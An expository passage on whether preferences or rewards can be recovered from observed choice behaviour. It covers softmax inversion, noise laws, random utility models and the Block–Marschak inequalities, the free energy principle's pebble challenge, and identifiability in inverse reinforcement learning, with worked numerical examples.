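To see why, compare an old and a new set of utilities that differ by more than a constant, and consider the group of options that gained the most utility. Whenever the errors led the system to choose from this group before, it still does, because no other option gained as much. If the errors are spread out without gaps, the system also sometimes switches to this group from another option. The group's total probability therefore rises, so the two sets of utilities can't produce the same distribution.

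This argument leaves open whether every distribution can be produced by some set of utilities. If the estimated frequencies could not be, there would be no utilities to recover from them. Norets and Takahashi (2013), in *On the surjectivity of the mapping between utilities and choice probabilities*, prove that some set of utilities produces every distribution without zeros. They assume only that the errors have a density, so that the probability is spread over a continuous range. They credit Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002) with an earlier proof under stronger assumptions.

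With two exits, raising the left exit's utility from very low to very high raises the probability of going left continuously from near 0 to near 1, so it passes through every value in between. With three exits, we can draw the possible distributions as a filled triangle whose corners stand for always taking one exit and whose sides stand for never taking one of them. We can also draw the utilities as a triangle, where each side stands for one exit being infinitely worse than the best one. The system never takes an infinitely worse exit, so the map from utilities to distributions sends each side to the matching side. The utility triangle is like a rubber sheet attached to a triangular frame. We can stretch and fold the sheet, but we can't open a hole in it without tearing it, so it still covers every distribution inside the frame. Norets and Takahashi prove the general case with the Borsuk–Ulam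 theorem, a result from topology.

The conditions on the errors matter, as three examples with two exits illustrate:

- **Errors without a density.** Take the errors from the quantal response example: +1.5 (with probability 0.8) or −6 for the left exit, and zero for the right. Leaving ties aside, the probability of going left is 0 if the left exit is more than 1.5 worse, 1 if it is more than 6 better, and 0.8 anywhere in between. The map misses almost every distribution.
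- **A density with a gap.** Suppose the left exit's error minus the right exit's error is equally likely to fall anywhere from −2 to −1 or from 1 to 2, but never in between. Every utility difference between −1 and 1 then produces an even split. All distributions have utilities behind them, but for the even split they are not unique. Norets and Takahashi exclude such cases by requiring the range of possible errors to be connected.
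- **Bounded errors.** Suppose the difference between the errors is equally likely to fall anywhere from −1 to 1. If the left exit is at least 1 better, the system always goes left. Zeros are now possible, but they identify the utility difference only as 1 or more.

Norets and Takahashi prove in general that if the errors are bounded and have a density, every distribution over the options can be produced by some utilities, including distributions that give some options zero probability. If every combination of errors is possible, as with the softmax rule or normally distributed errors, utilities can produce exactly the distributions that give every option positive probability, and each of these distributions determines the utilities up to an additive constant.

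### How much the noise law matters

Even when the inverse exists, the inferred utility difference depends heavily on the noise distribution. The table below gives the difference an observer would infer from the probability of going left, under three distributions for the difference between the two errors.

| Difference between the errors | Left 0.8 | Left 0.99 | Left 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (softmax at temperature 1) | 1.39 | 4.60 | no finite value |
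| Standard normal | 0.84 | 2.33 | no finite value |
| Uniform from −1 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | any value from 1 up |

Some of this disagreement is only about units, since the logistic errors are more spread out than the others, but changing the units can't remove all of it. Going from 0.8 to 0.99 multiplies the utility difference by 3.3 under the logistic law, by 2.8 under the normal law and by 1.6 under the uniform law. How much food the system would give up to avoid a cold exit therefore depends on which law we assume. Left is better under all three laws because they are symmetric around zero. In the quantal response example, the errors are not symmetric, and the system mostly goes left although it prefers the exit on the right.

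We cannot determine which noise law is correct from the observed distribution. For any law with a density, some utilities reproduce any given distribution that has no zero probabilities. As Norets and Takahashi point out, the probabilities therefore don't restrict the law unless we also restrict the utilities. Haile and colleagues found that we can also fit the data when the payoffs are known, by choosing the errors.

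Restricting the utilities can help us identify the noise law if we also vary the situation. Suppose we know that an exit's utility is proportional to the amount of food behind it. We can then change the amount on the left and plot how often the system goes left. The curve traces out the noise law, apart from its units. But we have to know beforehand that the system values food in this way, which is part of what we wanted to find out.

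### Adding and removing options

We can also test the softmax rule by changing the set of options. If the utilities and the temperature stay fixed, the ratio $P(a)/P(b)$ depends only on $u(a) - u(b)$, so it must stay the same when we add or remove other options. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce made this an axiom of his theory of choice in 1959, and economists call it the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Conversely, if all probabilities are positive and every ratio stays the same across sets of options, a softmax rule with fixed utilities fits all the choice probabilities exactly.

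In a standard counterexample, a commuter drives half of the time and takes a red bus the other half. Under the softmax rule, the car and the red bus therefore have the same utility. The bus company then introduces a blue bus that differs only in colour, so it must also have the same utility, and the rule predicts that the commuter will take each of the three a third of the time. But a choice of bus colours gives the commuter no reason to drive less. We would expect them to keep driving half of the time and to take each bus a quarter of the time, so that the ratio of car trips to red bus trips rises from 1 to 2.

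An observer who saw only the three-way choice would not notice a problem. The softmax rule fits 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 if the car is worth 0.69 more than each bus at temperature 1, but the two-way choice implied that the car and the bus were worth the same. The inferred utilities therefore depend on which options are available, and on whether we count the two buses as one option or two.

The example counts against the softmax rule but not against utility plus noise in general. Whatever puts the commuter off buses on a given morning probably applies to both colours, so the errors for the two buses should be positively correlated. With equal utilities, this can produce probabilities close to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Norets and Takahashi's theorem allows for such correlations, but the observer must know in advance which options resemble each other. A population in which half of the people always drive would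 also produce these numbers, with no noise in the choice between car and bus.

*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) studies models that include the resemblance between options. In these models, the choice probabilities for two options depend on their utility difference divided by a distance that measures how unlike the options are. Suppose a commuter chooses between two buses that are identical except that one arrives a minute earlier. If the earlier bus is better by 0.1 and the distance between the buses is 0.05, the ratio is 2 and the commuter will nearly always take the earlier one. If a car is better than a bus by 1 but the distance between them is 4, the ratio is 0.25 and the choice is much closer to even. A more one-sided choice can therefore reflect a smaller difference in utility.

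He and Natenzon prove that these models have a single testable implication, called moderate transitivity. Roughly, if a system chooses $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$ at least half of the time, it must choose $a$ over $c$ with at least the smaller of those two frequencies. This requirement is much weaker than Luce's axiom, so an observer can infer less about the utilities from it.

### Log-probability as utility

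So far, the logarithm of a probability has been evidence about utility, given a hypothesis about how the system chooses. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun go further and treat it as the utility itself. In their view, an observer can attribute purpose to a system that has no explicit reward signal, because some histories are more probable than others and we might say that this is because the system finds them more desirable. Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, impose three requirements on the reward $r$ of an event:

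- Rewards are real numbers.
- Rewards add up. The reward of having a coffee and a croissant is the reward of the coffee plus the reward of the croissant given that one already has the coffee.
- More probable events have higher rewards, and vice versa.

The only functions that satisfy these requirements have the form

$$r(x) = k \log P(x),$$

where $k$ is a positive constant that sets the units. The reason is that probabilities multiply where rewards add. If the coffee has probability 1/2, and the croissant has probability 1/2 given the coffee, then having both has probability 1/4. A reward that depends only on the probability must therefore give 1/4 twice the value it gives 1/2, and the logarithm is the only increasing function that works this way for all probabilities. With $k = 1$, the coffee has a reward of −0.69 and the full breakfast has a reward of −1.39. A certain event has a reward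 of 0, the highest possible value, and an impossible event gets minus infinity.

For the 0.8/0.2 system, the reward is −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. The difference is 1.39, the same as in the softmax inversion at temperature 1, but the two results mean different things. The softmax rule describes a system that prefers one option but sometimes chooses another, and this description can be false. Ortega and Braun's definition assigns a reward function to every distribution, so no behaviour could count as evidence that a system has no preferences.

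Almost all the philosophical assumptions are in the third requirement. It excludes a system that wants to go right but steers badly, and it treats a habit of going left as a desire to go left. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) consider an exception, an adversary that gives less probability to events with higher utility, which they describe by making the constant negative. With $k = -1$, the 0.8/0.2 system prefers the right exit by 1.39. The same distribution therefore supports opposite preferences, and an observer has to decide whether the system is working for or against the utility function.

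These rewards also differ from ordinary utilities in how they treat combined events. Going either left or right is certain at the junction, so it has a reward of 0, which is higher than the reward of either exit alone. The ordinary utility of an uncertain prospect can't exceed that of its best outcome. The rewards also depend on how we divide up the options. Suppose there are two identical doors on the left and the system takes each with probability 0.4. Each door then has an advantage of only 0.69 over the right exit, while the left side as a whole still has an advantage of 1.39.

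Another consequence is that more predictable systems have higher expected reward under the utilities inferred from their own behaviour. The expected reward is minus the entropy, which measures how uncertain the outcome is. A coin toss has an expected reward of −0.69 and the 0.8/0.2 system has −0.50. Any system that never varies has 0, the maximum, whether it always goes left or always goes right.

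Ortega and Braun have a partial answer to this when a system interacts with an environment. They describe the system by a distribution over both its actions and the inputs it receives, while the actual inputs come from the environment. If the system assigns a probability of 0.9 to finding food but finds it only half the time, the mismatch lowers its expected reward by 0.51 on each occasion. A system can therefore fail to get what it wants. But an observer sees only how often the system finds food, and the system's actions need not reveal that it expected to find food with probability 0.9.

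Their 2011 paper also offers a reason why a system with ordinary utilities would follow the softmax rule. Finding the best option takes effort, so the system starts from a default policy $Q$ and pays a cost for moving away from it, in proportion to the relative entropy between the two distributions. Ortega and Braun motivate this cost with physics, where compressing a gas to make a particle's position less uncertain takes work. The best trade-off between utility and cost is

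$$P(a) \propto Q(a)\,\exp(u(a)/\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the price of information and plays the role of the temperature. If the default gives every option the same probability, this is the softmax rule. Otherwise, we can only infer the utilities if we know the default. With $\alpha = 1$, the following combinations all produce 0.8/0.2.

| Default policy (left, right) | Utility of left minus utility of right |
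|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.8 | 2.77 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.39 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | −0.81 |

In the third row, the system has no preference and follows its habit. In the last row, it prefers the right exit but hasn't put in enough effort to overcome a strong habit of going left. With a default that gives 1/2 to the car and 1/4 to each bus, the model can explain the commuter's behaviour without any difference in utility. But the default is one more thing we can adjust to fit any distribution.

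### Long-run states as preferences

The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, applies a similar idea to the states a system occupies. A fish spends its life in water, and a human body stays close to 37 °C. The principle describes a system that persists in this way as keeping its surprise low, where the surprise of a state is minus the logarithm of its probability. Free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of what the system senses, and is easier to calculate than the surprise itself.

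Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, define the value of a state as $V(x) = \log p(x)$, where $p$ is the system's long-run distribution over states. As *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) explains, a steady state in this literature means that the distribution has stopped changing, so a fish can be in a steady state while it swims. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) suggests thinking of the steady-state distribution as the agent's preferences.

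Suppose a person's body temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 37 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Up to a constant, its value is

$$V(x) = -2(x - 37)^2,$$

so 38 °C is worth 2 less than 37 °C. Friston and Ao relate this to how the system moves. Its average motion is

$$f = (\Gamma + Q)\,\nabla V.$$

Here $\nabla V$ points in the direction in which value increases fastest, and $\Gamma$ measures the strength of the random disturbances. The $\Gamma$ part of the motion moves the system towards higher value and so balances the disturbances, which spread the states out. The $Q$ part (a matrix, not the default policy above) moves the system between states of equal value. Friston and Ao show that the long-run distribution is $\exp(V)$ whatever $Q$ is.

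Value therefore doesn't determine behaviour. For example, one system might always walk around three rooms in the same direction, while another moves to one of the other two rooms at random. Both spend a third of their time in each room, so all rooms have the same value for both. Friston and Ao accept that value is an incomplete description of a policy. They also note that their approach reverses the usual order of explanation, because optimal control theory derives the policy from the value function, while they derive value from the policy. This makes it doubtful that $V$ explains why the system behaves as it does.

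### Does a stone have preferences?

The temperature of a stone on a beach also has a long-run distribution. If that distribution is normal, with a mean of 15 °C and a standard deviation of 5 °C, then the utility of 25 °C is 2 lower than that of 15 °C. By this measure, the stone's preference for 15 °C over 25 °C is exactly as strong as the person's preference for 37 °C over 38 °C.

van Es and Kirchhoff (2021), in *Between pebbles and organisms*, discuss a closely related objection, which they call the pebble challenge. The free energy principle applies to anything with a Markov blanket, a set of boundary states that separates a system statistically from its surroundings. If we know the boundary states, learning the internal states tells us nothing more about the outside. A pebble's surface can serve as such a boundary, so we can describe the pebble as minimising free energy and thus as making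 inferences about its environment. Van Es and Kirchhoff are concerned with inference and the nature of life, but the same problem arises for preferences. If the method applies to everything that lasts, finding that a system has preferences tells us little more than that it lasts.

One reply is that living things are far from equilibrium. A plant has to exchange matter and energy with its environment to stay alive, while a pebble remains a pebble without doing so. Van Es and Kirchhoff agree that this excludes the pebble, but they point out that some non-living systems also maintain themselves far from equilibrium. Organisms also satisfy the steady-state condition only approximately and for limited periods. A caterpillar that becomes a butterfly, for example, does not stay in the same distribution of states.

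Friston has also distinguished active from inert systems by how much their internal states vary. A pebble counts as inert because its internal states hardly change. Van Es and Kirchhoff object that this is a difference of degree. Their example is a beach, which remains a beach while its many pebbles respond differently to waves and weather. The internal states of a large enough beach might vary as much as those of a bacterium.

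Van Es and Kirchhoff prefer to look at how a system's processes depend on each other. They call a system autonomous if each of its processes enables and is enabled by another process in the system, and would stop without that support. In a cell, metabolism produces the membrane, the membrane lets the cell control what enters and leaves, and this exchange keeps the metabolism going. A pebble's history has no such loop. The river carries it along and other stones wear it down, but neither its movement nor its wear keeps the river flowing. Van Es and Kirchhoff try to express autonomy in terms of the free energy principle and conclude that they can capture only a limited version of autonomy this way.

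Their criterion separates the pebble from the cell, but other cases are less clear. In a burning candle, heat melts the wax, the molten wax feeds the flame, and the flame produces the heat. If any of these processes stops, they all stop. Whether the flame is autonomous may depend on whether we think it makes its own boundary, as a cell does.

*Response to Karl Friston* instead treats the free energy principle as an idealised model, comparing it to Galileo's idealisations. If $V$ is only a convenient way to describe a distribution, we can calculate it for a stone without implying that the stone has preferences, but calculating it for a person doesn't establish that the person has those preferences either.

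An intervention of the kind Kenton and colleagues use distinguishes the person from the stone. If we move both somewhere 10 °C warmer, the stone warms up with the air, while the person sweats and stays near 37 °C. The stone's original distribution reflected the local weather, and the person's was partly the result of regulation, but the formula for $V$ treats them the same way.

Even a perfect test for which systems have preferences would not show that their long-run distributions reveal those preferences. A prisoner is autonomous but spends most of the day in a cell, so the cell has a high value by this measure. A defender of the measure could reply that the relevant distribution is the one the prisoner's own model of the world specifies as a target. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* describes policies as leading, on average, to such a target. On this view, the prisoner can prefer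 to be outside, but an observer cannot infer that preference from where the prisoner spends time without first knowing how free the prisoner is to act on it.

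## From choices across many menus to a population of preferences

If cars and buses each carry half of a town's commuters, half of the commuters may always drive, or every commuter may drive half of the time. The random utility model, which goes back to Block and Marschak (1959), covers both cases. For each choice, a ranking of all the options, without ties, is drawn from a fixed probability distribution. The chooser then takes the highest-ranked option on the menu (the set of options on offer).

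An observer who knows the choice probabilities for every menu tries to recover a distribution over rankings instead of a single goal. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) points out that the randomness may lie within one individual or reflect differences between people. The softmax rule with fixed utilities is a special case, because adding a random error to each utility and sorting the totals gives a random ranking.

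For a single menu, the model can fit any choice probabilities. To get 0.8/0.2 at the junction, we let 80% of the rankings put left first. We can test the model only by comparing choices across menus.

### Three options

Write abc for the ranking that puts a first, b second and c third, and suppose the six possible rankings have these probabilities:

| abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
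| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Adding up the rankings in which each option beats the others on the menu gives the choice probabilities:

| Menu | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| a, b | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| a, c | 0.55 | | 0.45 |
| b, c | | 0.60 | 0.40 |

An observer who has only the second table can work out the first. When c leaves the menu, a's share rises from 0.40 to 0.50. The extra 0.10 must come from the ranking with c first and a second, so cab has probability 0.10. When a leaves, b's share rises by 0.30, which is the probability of abc. All six probabilities can be found this way, so the map from distributions to choices is injective for three options.

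We can calculate the same six gains for any choice data on three options. They always add up to 1, because when one option is removed, the gains of the other two add up to the probability it had, and the three options' probabilities add up to 1. If none of the gains is negative, they form a distribution over rankings that reproduces the data.

### The decoy effect

A gain is negative if an option becomes more popular when a rival joins the menu. Suppose a shopper buys a and b equally often until the shop adds c, which resembles a but is slightly worse in every respect. The shopper never buys c, but a's share rises to 0.6. This is a decoy effect, and reproducing it would require a probability of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 for the ranking cab. No distribution over rankings fits, because every ranking that puts a above both b and c also puts a above b, so a's share can't be larger on the full menu than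 on the menu of a and b.

Someone who shows a decoy effect can still have a goal. Suppose a diner always wants the dish priced closest to the menu's average. If the dishes cost 10, 16 and 18, the average is 14.67 and the diner orders the one for 16. If the restaurant adds a dish for 30, the average rises to 18.5 and the diner orders the one for 18, which they would never have chosen from the first menu. The diner's goal is the same in both cases, but it isn't a fixed ranking of dishes.

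### The Block–Marschak inequalities

With four options, comparing two menus at a time is no longer enough to tell whether a population of rankings could produce the shares. Suppose c's share is 0.1 on the full menu, 0.4 if either a or b is removed, and 0.5 if both are. Each removal raises c's share, so there is no decoy effect. Removing b from the full menu adds 0.3 from rankings with only b above c, and removing a adds 0.3 from rankings with only a above c. These two groups don't overlap, and both rank c above d, as does the 0.1 of the population that ranks c first. So c's share on the menu of c and d should be at least 0.7, but it is only 0.5.

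The Block–Marschak inequalities rule out all such conflicts. For an option $x$ on a menu $A$, let

$$q(x,A) = \sum_{B \supseteq A} (-1)^{|B \setminus A|}\,P_B(x),$$

where the sum runs over $A$ and all larger menus that contain it, $P_B(x)$ is the probability of choosing $x$ from menu $B$, and $|B \setminus A|$ is the number of extra options in $B$. The inequalities require $q(x,A) \ge 0$ for every menu and every option on it. In the example, $q$ for c on the menu of c and d is 0.5 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.2.

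If the choices come from a distribution over rankings, $q(x,A)$ is the probability of drawing a ranking that puts everything outside $A$ above $x$, and $x$ above the rest of $A$. A probability can't be negative, so the inequalities are necessary. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) credits this half of the theorem to Block and Marschak. Falmagne proved the other half in 1978, showing that some distribution over rankings produces the choices whenever all the inequalities hold.

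*Identification in the Random Utility Model* (Turansick, 2021) uses a network that makes Falmagne's half easier to follow. The network starts at the full menu, and each step removes one option until none are left. Each ranking is a route through the network that removes the favourite first, then the runner-up, and so on. The step that removes $x$ from $A$ carries a flow of $q(x,A)$, and the flow into each intermediate menu equals the flow out of it. If no flow is negative, we can find a route with a positive flow on every step, give its ranking the smallest flow on the route as its probability, subtract that amount from each step on the route, and repeat until no flow remains. The resulting distribution over rankings produces the observed choices.

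Some choice probabilities therefore can't come from any distribution over rankings, so a system can fail the test. In *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly* (McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2020), 141 people chose six times from each of the 26 menus containing at least two of five lotteries. The study compared random utility with a hypothesis that puts no restrictions on the choice probabilities. It found strong evidence that a large majority of the participants satisfy the inequalities, and strong evidence against random utility for four people. Because the test treats each person separately, a mixture of people can't explain its results. But someone with a single fixed set of utilities who makes softmax errors would also pass, so passing doesn't show that a person's preferences change.

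### Four options and Fishburn's example

Peter Fishburn (1998) gave a simple example in which two different distributions over rankings produce the same choices from every menu:

- **Group 1:** half abcd, half badc.
- **Group 2:** half abdc, half bacd.

If a menu contains both a and b, both groups choose each of these options half of the time. If it contains only one of them, they always choose that option. If it contains only c and d, they choose each half of the time. The groups choose with the same frequencies from every menu, even though they have no ranking in common.

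Each ranking consists of an upper part, ab or ba, and a lower part, cd or dc. The lower part affects a choice only when neither a nor b is available, and then the upper part has no effect. The choices therefore determine how common each part is, but not how often each upper part occurs with each lower part. Their fibre contains every distribution in which abcd and badc each have probability $t$ and abdc and bacd each have probability 1/2 − $t$, for any $t$ from 0 to 1/2.

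Suppose a café serves drinks a and b in the morning and c and d in the evening, and wants to send everyone who chose a in the morning a voucher for their favourite evening drink. It should send vouchers for c if its customers are Group 1, and for d if they are Group 2. The café can't tell from its total sales which group it has.

Turansick proves that all failures of uniqueness have this form. A distribution over rankings is the only explanation of its choices unless it gives positive probability to two rankings that have the same set of options at the top but order both that set and the remaining options differently. *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2024) shows how to get from any distribution to any other that gives the same choice probabilities, by repeatedly exchanging the lower parts of two such rankings and moving some probability from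 the old pair to the new pair.

The softmax rule gives every ranking a positive probability, so with four or more options, several distributions over rankings always produce the same choice probabilities. An observer who knows that a system follows the softmax rule can recover its utilities up to a constant, but one who assumes only that it chooses according to a randomly drawn ranking can't tell which of these distributions is the right one.

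The problem grows fast with the number of options $n$, because a distribution over the $n!$ possible rankings has $n! - 1$ free probabilities, since they must add up to 1. For the same reason, a menu of $k$ options gives the observer only $k - 1$ independent choice probabilities.

| Options | Rankings | Free probabilities of rankings | Independent choice probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
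| 4 | 24 | 23 | 17 |
| 5 | 120 | 119 | 49 |
| 9 | 362,880 | 362,879 | 1,793 |

We could restore uniqueness by allowing only some rankings. Chambers and Turansick (2024), in *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice*, prove that the largest set of rankings that guarantees uniqueness has $(n-2)2^{n-1} + 2$ members, one more than the number in the last column. With five options, we would have to exclude at least 70 of the 120 rankings in advance, and with nine options, more than 99.5% of all rankings.

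### Assumptions that restore uniqueness

Single-crossing is one restriction that works. Suppose the options have a natural order, such as political candidates from left to right. We assume that the voters' rankings can be lined up so that, along the line, the preference between any two candidates changes at most once, and always in favour of the one further to the right. Turansick applies this to Fishburn's example. If the order of the options is a, b, c, d, only Group 1 satisfies the condition, but if it is a, b, d, c, only Group 2 does. The choices are the same in both cases, so which group we infer depends only on the order we assume.

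Another approach is to add lotteries over the original options. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) proved that the distribution is unique if the options include all such lotteries and every ranking follows expected utility. In Fishburn's example, lotteries distinguish the two groups. A menu could contain four coin tosses, each giving a or b on heads and c or d on tails. An expected-utility maximiser chooses the toss with their favourite of a and b and their favourite of c and d. Everyone in Group 1 therefore chooses a with c or b with d, while everyone in Group 2 chooses a with d or b with c.

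*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) studies what happens when people depart from expected utility, as they do in many experiments. Uniqueness still holds if the only departure is disappointment aversion, which adds one number for how differently a person treats outcomes above and below the lottery's overall value. If each prize instead has its own weight in addition to its utility, uniqueness holds for three prizes but fails for four or more. Lin concludes that staying close to expected utility, with only a few extra parameters, does not guarantee uniqueness.

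### One noisy chooser, many consistent ones, or a changing goal

Even if the recovered distribution of rankings were unique, we still wouldn't know whose rankings they were. Suppose we counted exits at the junction without recording who took them, and 80% were to the left. Every system may prefer left and go right by mistake one time in five. Alternatively, 80% of the systems may always go left and the rest always right, or a single system may want to be on the left on 80% of days and on the right on the others. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help, because steering a system left helps it if it was going right by mistake, but not if it wants to be on the right that day.

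Researchers often face this problem because they pool choices from many people. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, discusses an experiment on snack foods in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. If choice probabilities depended only on utility differences, KitKat should have beaten fruit snacks more than 84% of the time. One explanation is that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But Si shows that a population of people who never err could also produce these numbers:

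| Ranking | Si's population | Another population |
|---|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit | 58% | 42% |
| KitKat, fruit, M&M's | 3% | 19% |
| Fruit, KitKat, M&M's | 23% | 23% |
| Fruit, M&M's, KitKat | 16% | 0% |
| M&M's, fruit, KitKat | 0% | 16% |

The other population gives the same results for all three pairs. We could tell the two apart by offering all three snacks at once, since M&M's would then sell only in the second population.

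Some pooled data do favour one explanation. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, at least 80% of a population with fixed rankings must put A above C. A result of 60% therefore doesn't fit such a population, though it could come from one chooser who finds A and C hard to compare. Conversely, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time, no single utility scale fits, but three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB do. In the snack data and in an experiment on judging the similarity of images, Si finds that differences between people are enough to explain the simpler model's failures.

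Observing the same individual more than once gives more direct evidence. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (de Paula and Tamer, 2026) studies this for choices such as whether to enrol in a programme after a reminder. If individual $i$ has a fixed probability $p_i$ of choosing an option and choices are independent, the probability that a randomly chosen individual's two choices differ is the population average of $2p_i(1-p_i)$. At the junction, if every system goes left with probability 0.8, 32% will switch. If each system always takes the same exit, none will. If half always go left and the other half go left with probability 0.6, the overall share going left is still 80%, but 24% will switch.

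Two choices per individual reveal how much the probabilities $p_i$ vary across the population, and further choices reveal more about their distribution. We would need a very long record for each individual to recover the distribution completely.

Repetition also helps to separate noise from a changing goal, provided that the goal lasts for a while. Suppose a system chooses a new ranking every morning, and we offer it the same choice twice in a row and again the next day:

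| Source of the 0.8/0.2 split | Switches immediately | Switches the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Every system prefers left but slips | 32% | 32% |
| Each system has its own fixed ranking | 0% | 0% |
| Each system draws a new ranking every day | 0% | 32% |

If the system instead draws a new ranking before every choice, its record looks exactly like that of the noisy system. We can't tell whether it went right by mistake or because it ranked right first for that choice, however many times the choice is repeated.

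Joint choices from different menus can distinguish the two groups in Fishburn's example in the same way. Suppose each person keeps the same ranking while choosing between a and b and then between c and d. Everyone who takes a also takes c in Group 1 and d in Group 2. But if a single system draws a new ranking before each choice, all four combinations are equally common under both distributions. *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020) finds that, for suitably restricted preferences over lotteries, joint choices from a small number of menus are enough to identify the distribution. Li (2021), in *Dynamic Random Choice*, extends random utility and the Block–Marschak sums to choices over time.

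These comparisons can mislead us if one choice affects the next. A system that turns left because it turned left last time will switch less often, and we might mistake its habit for a stable preference. De Paula and Tamer point out a partial check. If the probabilities are fixed and the choices are independent, only the number of left turns matters, so left-left-right should be as common as right-left-left. If it isn't, at least one of these assumptions is wrong, but the cause could be a habit, errors that persist from one choice to the next, or a change in preferences. People can also report how likely they are to choose each option, and they often give probabilities strictly between 0 and 100%. De Paula and Tamer suggest using these reports to reduce the number of repetitions needed, and checking them against a short record of actual choices.

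## From policies to reward functions in sequential decisions

Many choices also determine what a system can do next, so it may accept a poor outcome now to be in a better position later. An observer then has to separate what the system values about the action itself from what it values about the situation the action leads to.

The standard model for such situations is the Markov decision process, which has five parts:

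- a set of states the system can be in
- a set of actions it can take
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action
- a reward function $r(s,a)$, which gives a number for each action $a$ in each state $s$
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step the system has to wait for it

"Markov" means that what happens next depends on the current state, not on how the system reached it. The system aims to maximize the expected discounted sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer sees the policy and knows every part of the process except the reward function.

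The running example has two rooms. In each room the system can stay or go to the other room, and both actions always succeed. It stays with probability 0.8 in both rooms, and the discount factor is 0.9.

### Why optimal behaviour reveals little

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000, assumed that the observed policy is optimal. This assumption allows a degenerate solution in which every action in every state has a reward of 0. No policy then earns more than any other, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that no series of experiments can exclude this solution, because an agent with a constant reward may do anything in each new environment.

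Ng and Russell also described the other solutions. Suppose the reward depends only on the state the system arrives in, and write it as a list $R$ with one number per state. Let $P_a$ be the table of transition probabilities under action $a$, and $P_\pi$ the same table under the observed policy. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0.$$

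The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ gives the future reward the policy collects from each state. The inequality therefore requires the policy's action to lead, on average, to states at least as good as those any other action would lead to. These conditions are linear in $R$, so a whole region of reward functions usually satisfies them. If a system always goes from the first room to the second and then stays there, we learn only that the second room's reward is at least as high as the first's.

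The 80% system is even less informative under this assumption. An optimal agent randomises only between equally good actions, so the system would have to be indifferent between staying and going.

### The rewards behind a softmax policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that values some randomness. At every step it receives its reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of its choice. Let $V(s)$ be the highest total it can expect from state $s$, with these bonuses included. The value of taking action $a$ and continuing in the best way is

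$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[V(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The best compromise between value and entropy is a softmax rule with temperature $\lambda$, applied to $Q$ instead of the immediate reward:

$$\pi(a|s) = \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\lambda}\right), \qquad V(s) = \lambda \log \sum_a \exp\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

To run this backwards, we take logarithms, which gives $Q(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + V(s)$, and then subtract the future part of $Q$:

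$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma\,E[V(s')].$$

Every reward that produces the policy therefore has this form. But the observer sees $\pi$ and not $V$, and Cao and colleagues prove that any function $v$ of the state can take the place of $V$. To see why, define the reward with $v$ in the formula, and check whether $v$ satisfies the equation for $V$. The value of each action becomes $\lambda \log \pi(a|s) + v(s)$, so the right-hand side of that equation is

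$$\lambda \log \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\exp\left(\frac{v(s)}{\lambda}\right) = v(s),$$

because the probabilities add up to 1. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so $v$ really is the agent's value function and $\pi$ its policy.

Every policy that gives each action positive probability in every state comes from some reward, so the map from rewards to policies is surjective onto those policies. It is not injective, because each choice of $v$ gives a different reward for the same policy. The fibre of each policy therefore has one dimension per state, which matches a count of parameters. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function has $nk$ numbers, but a policy has only $n(k-1)$ free probabilities, which leaves $n$ numbers undetermined. If there is just one state, the only freedom is an added constant, as for the softmax rule with a known temperature.

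### Two rewards for the same behaviour

Here are the rewards for the two rooms with $\lambda = 1$ and two choices of $v$. Each $v$ lists the value of the first room, then that of the second.

| Action | Reward if $v = (0, 0)$ | Reward if $v = (0, 10)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the first room | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Go from the first room | −1.61 | −10.61 |
| Stay in the second room | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Go from the second room | −1.61 | 8.39 |

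With $v = (0,0)$, the reward function mildly penalises moving and favours neither room. The rewards are the logarithms of the action probabilities, the same numbers Ortega and Braun's definition gives. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a constant value function, which amounts to treating the system as short-sighted.

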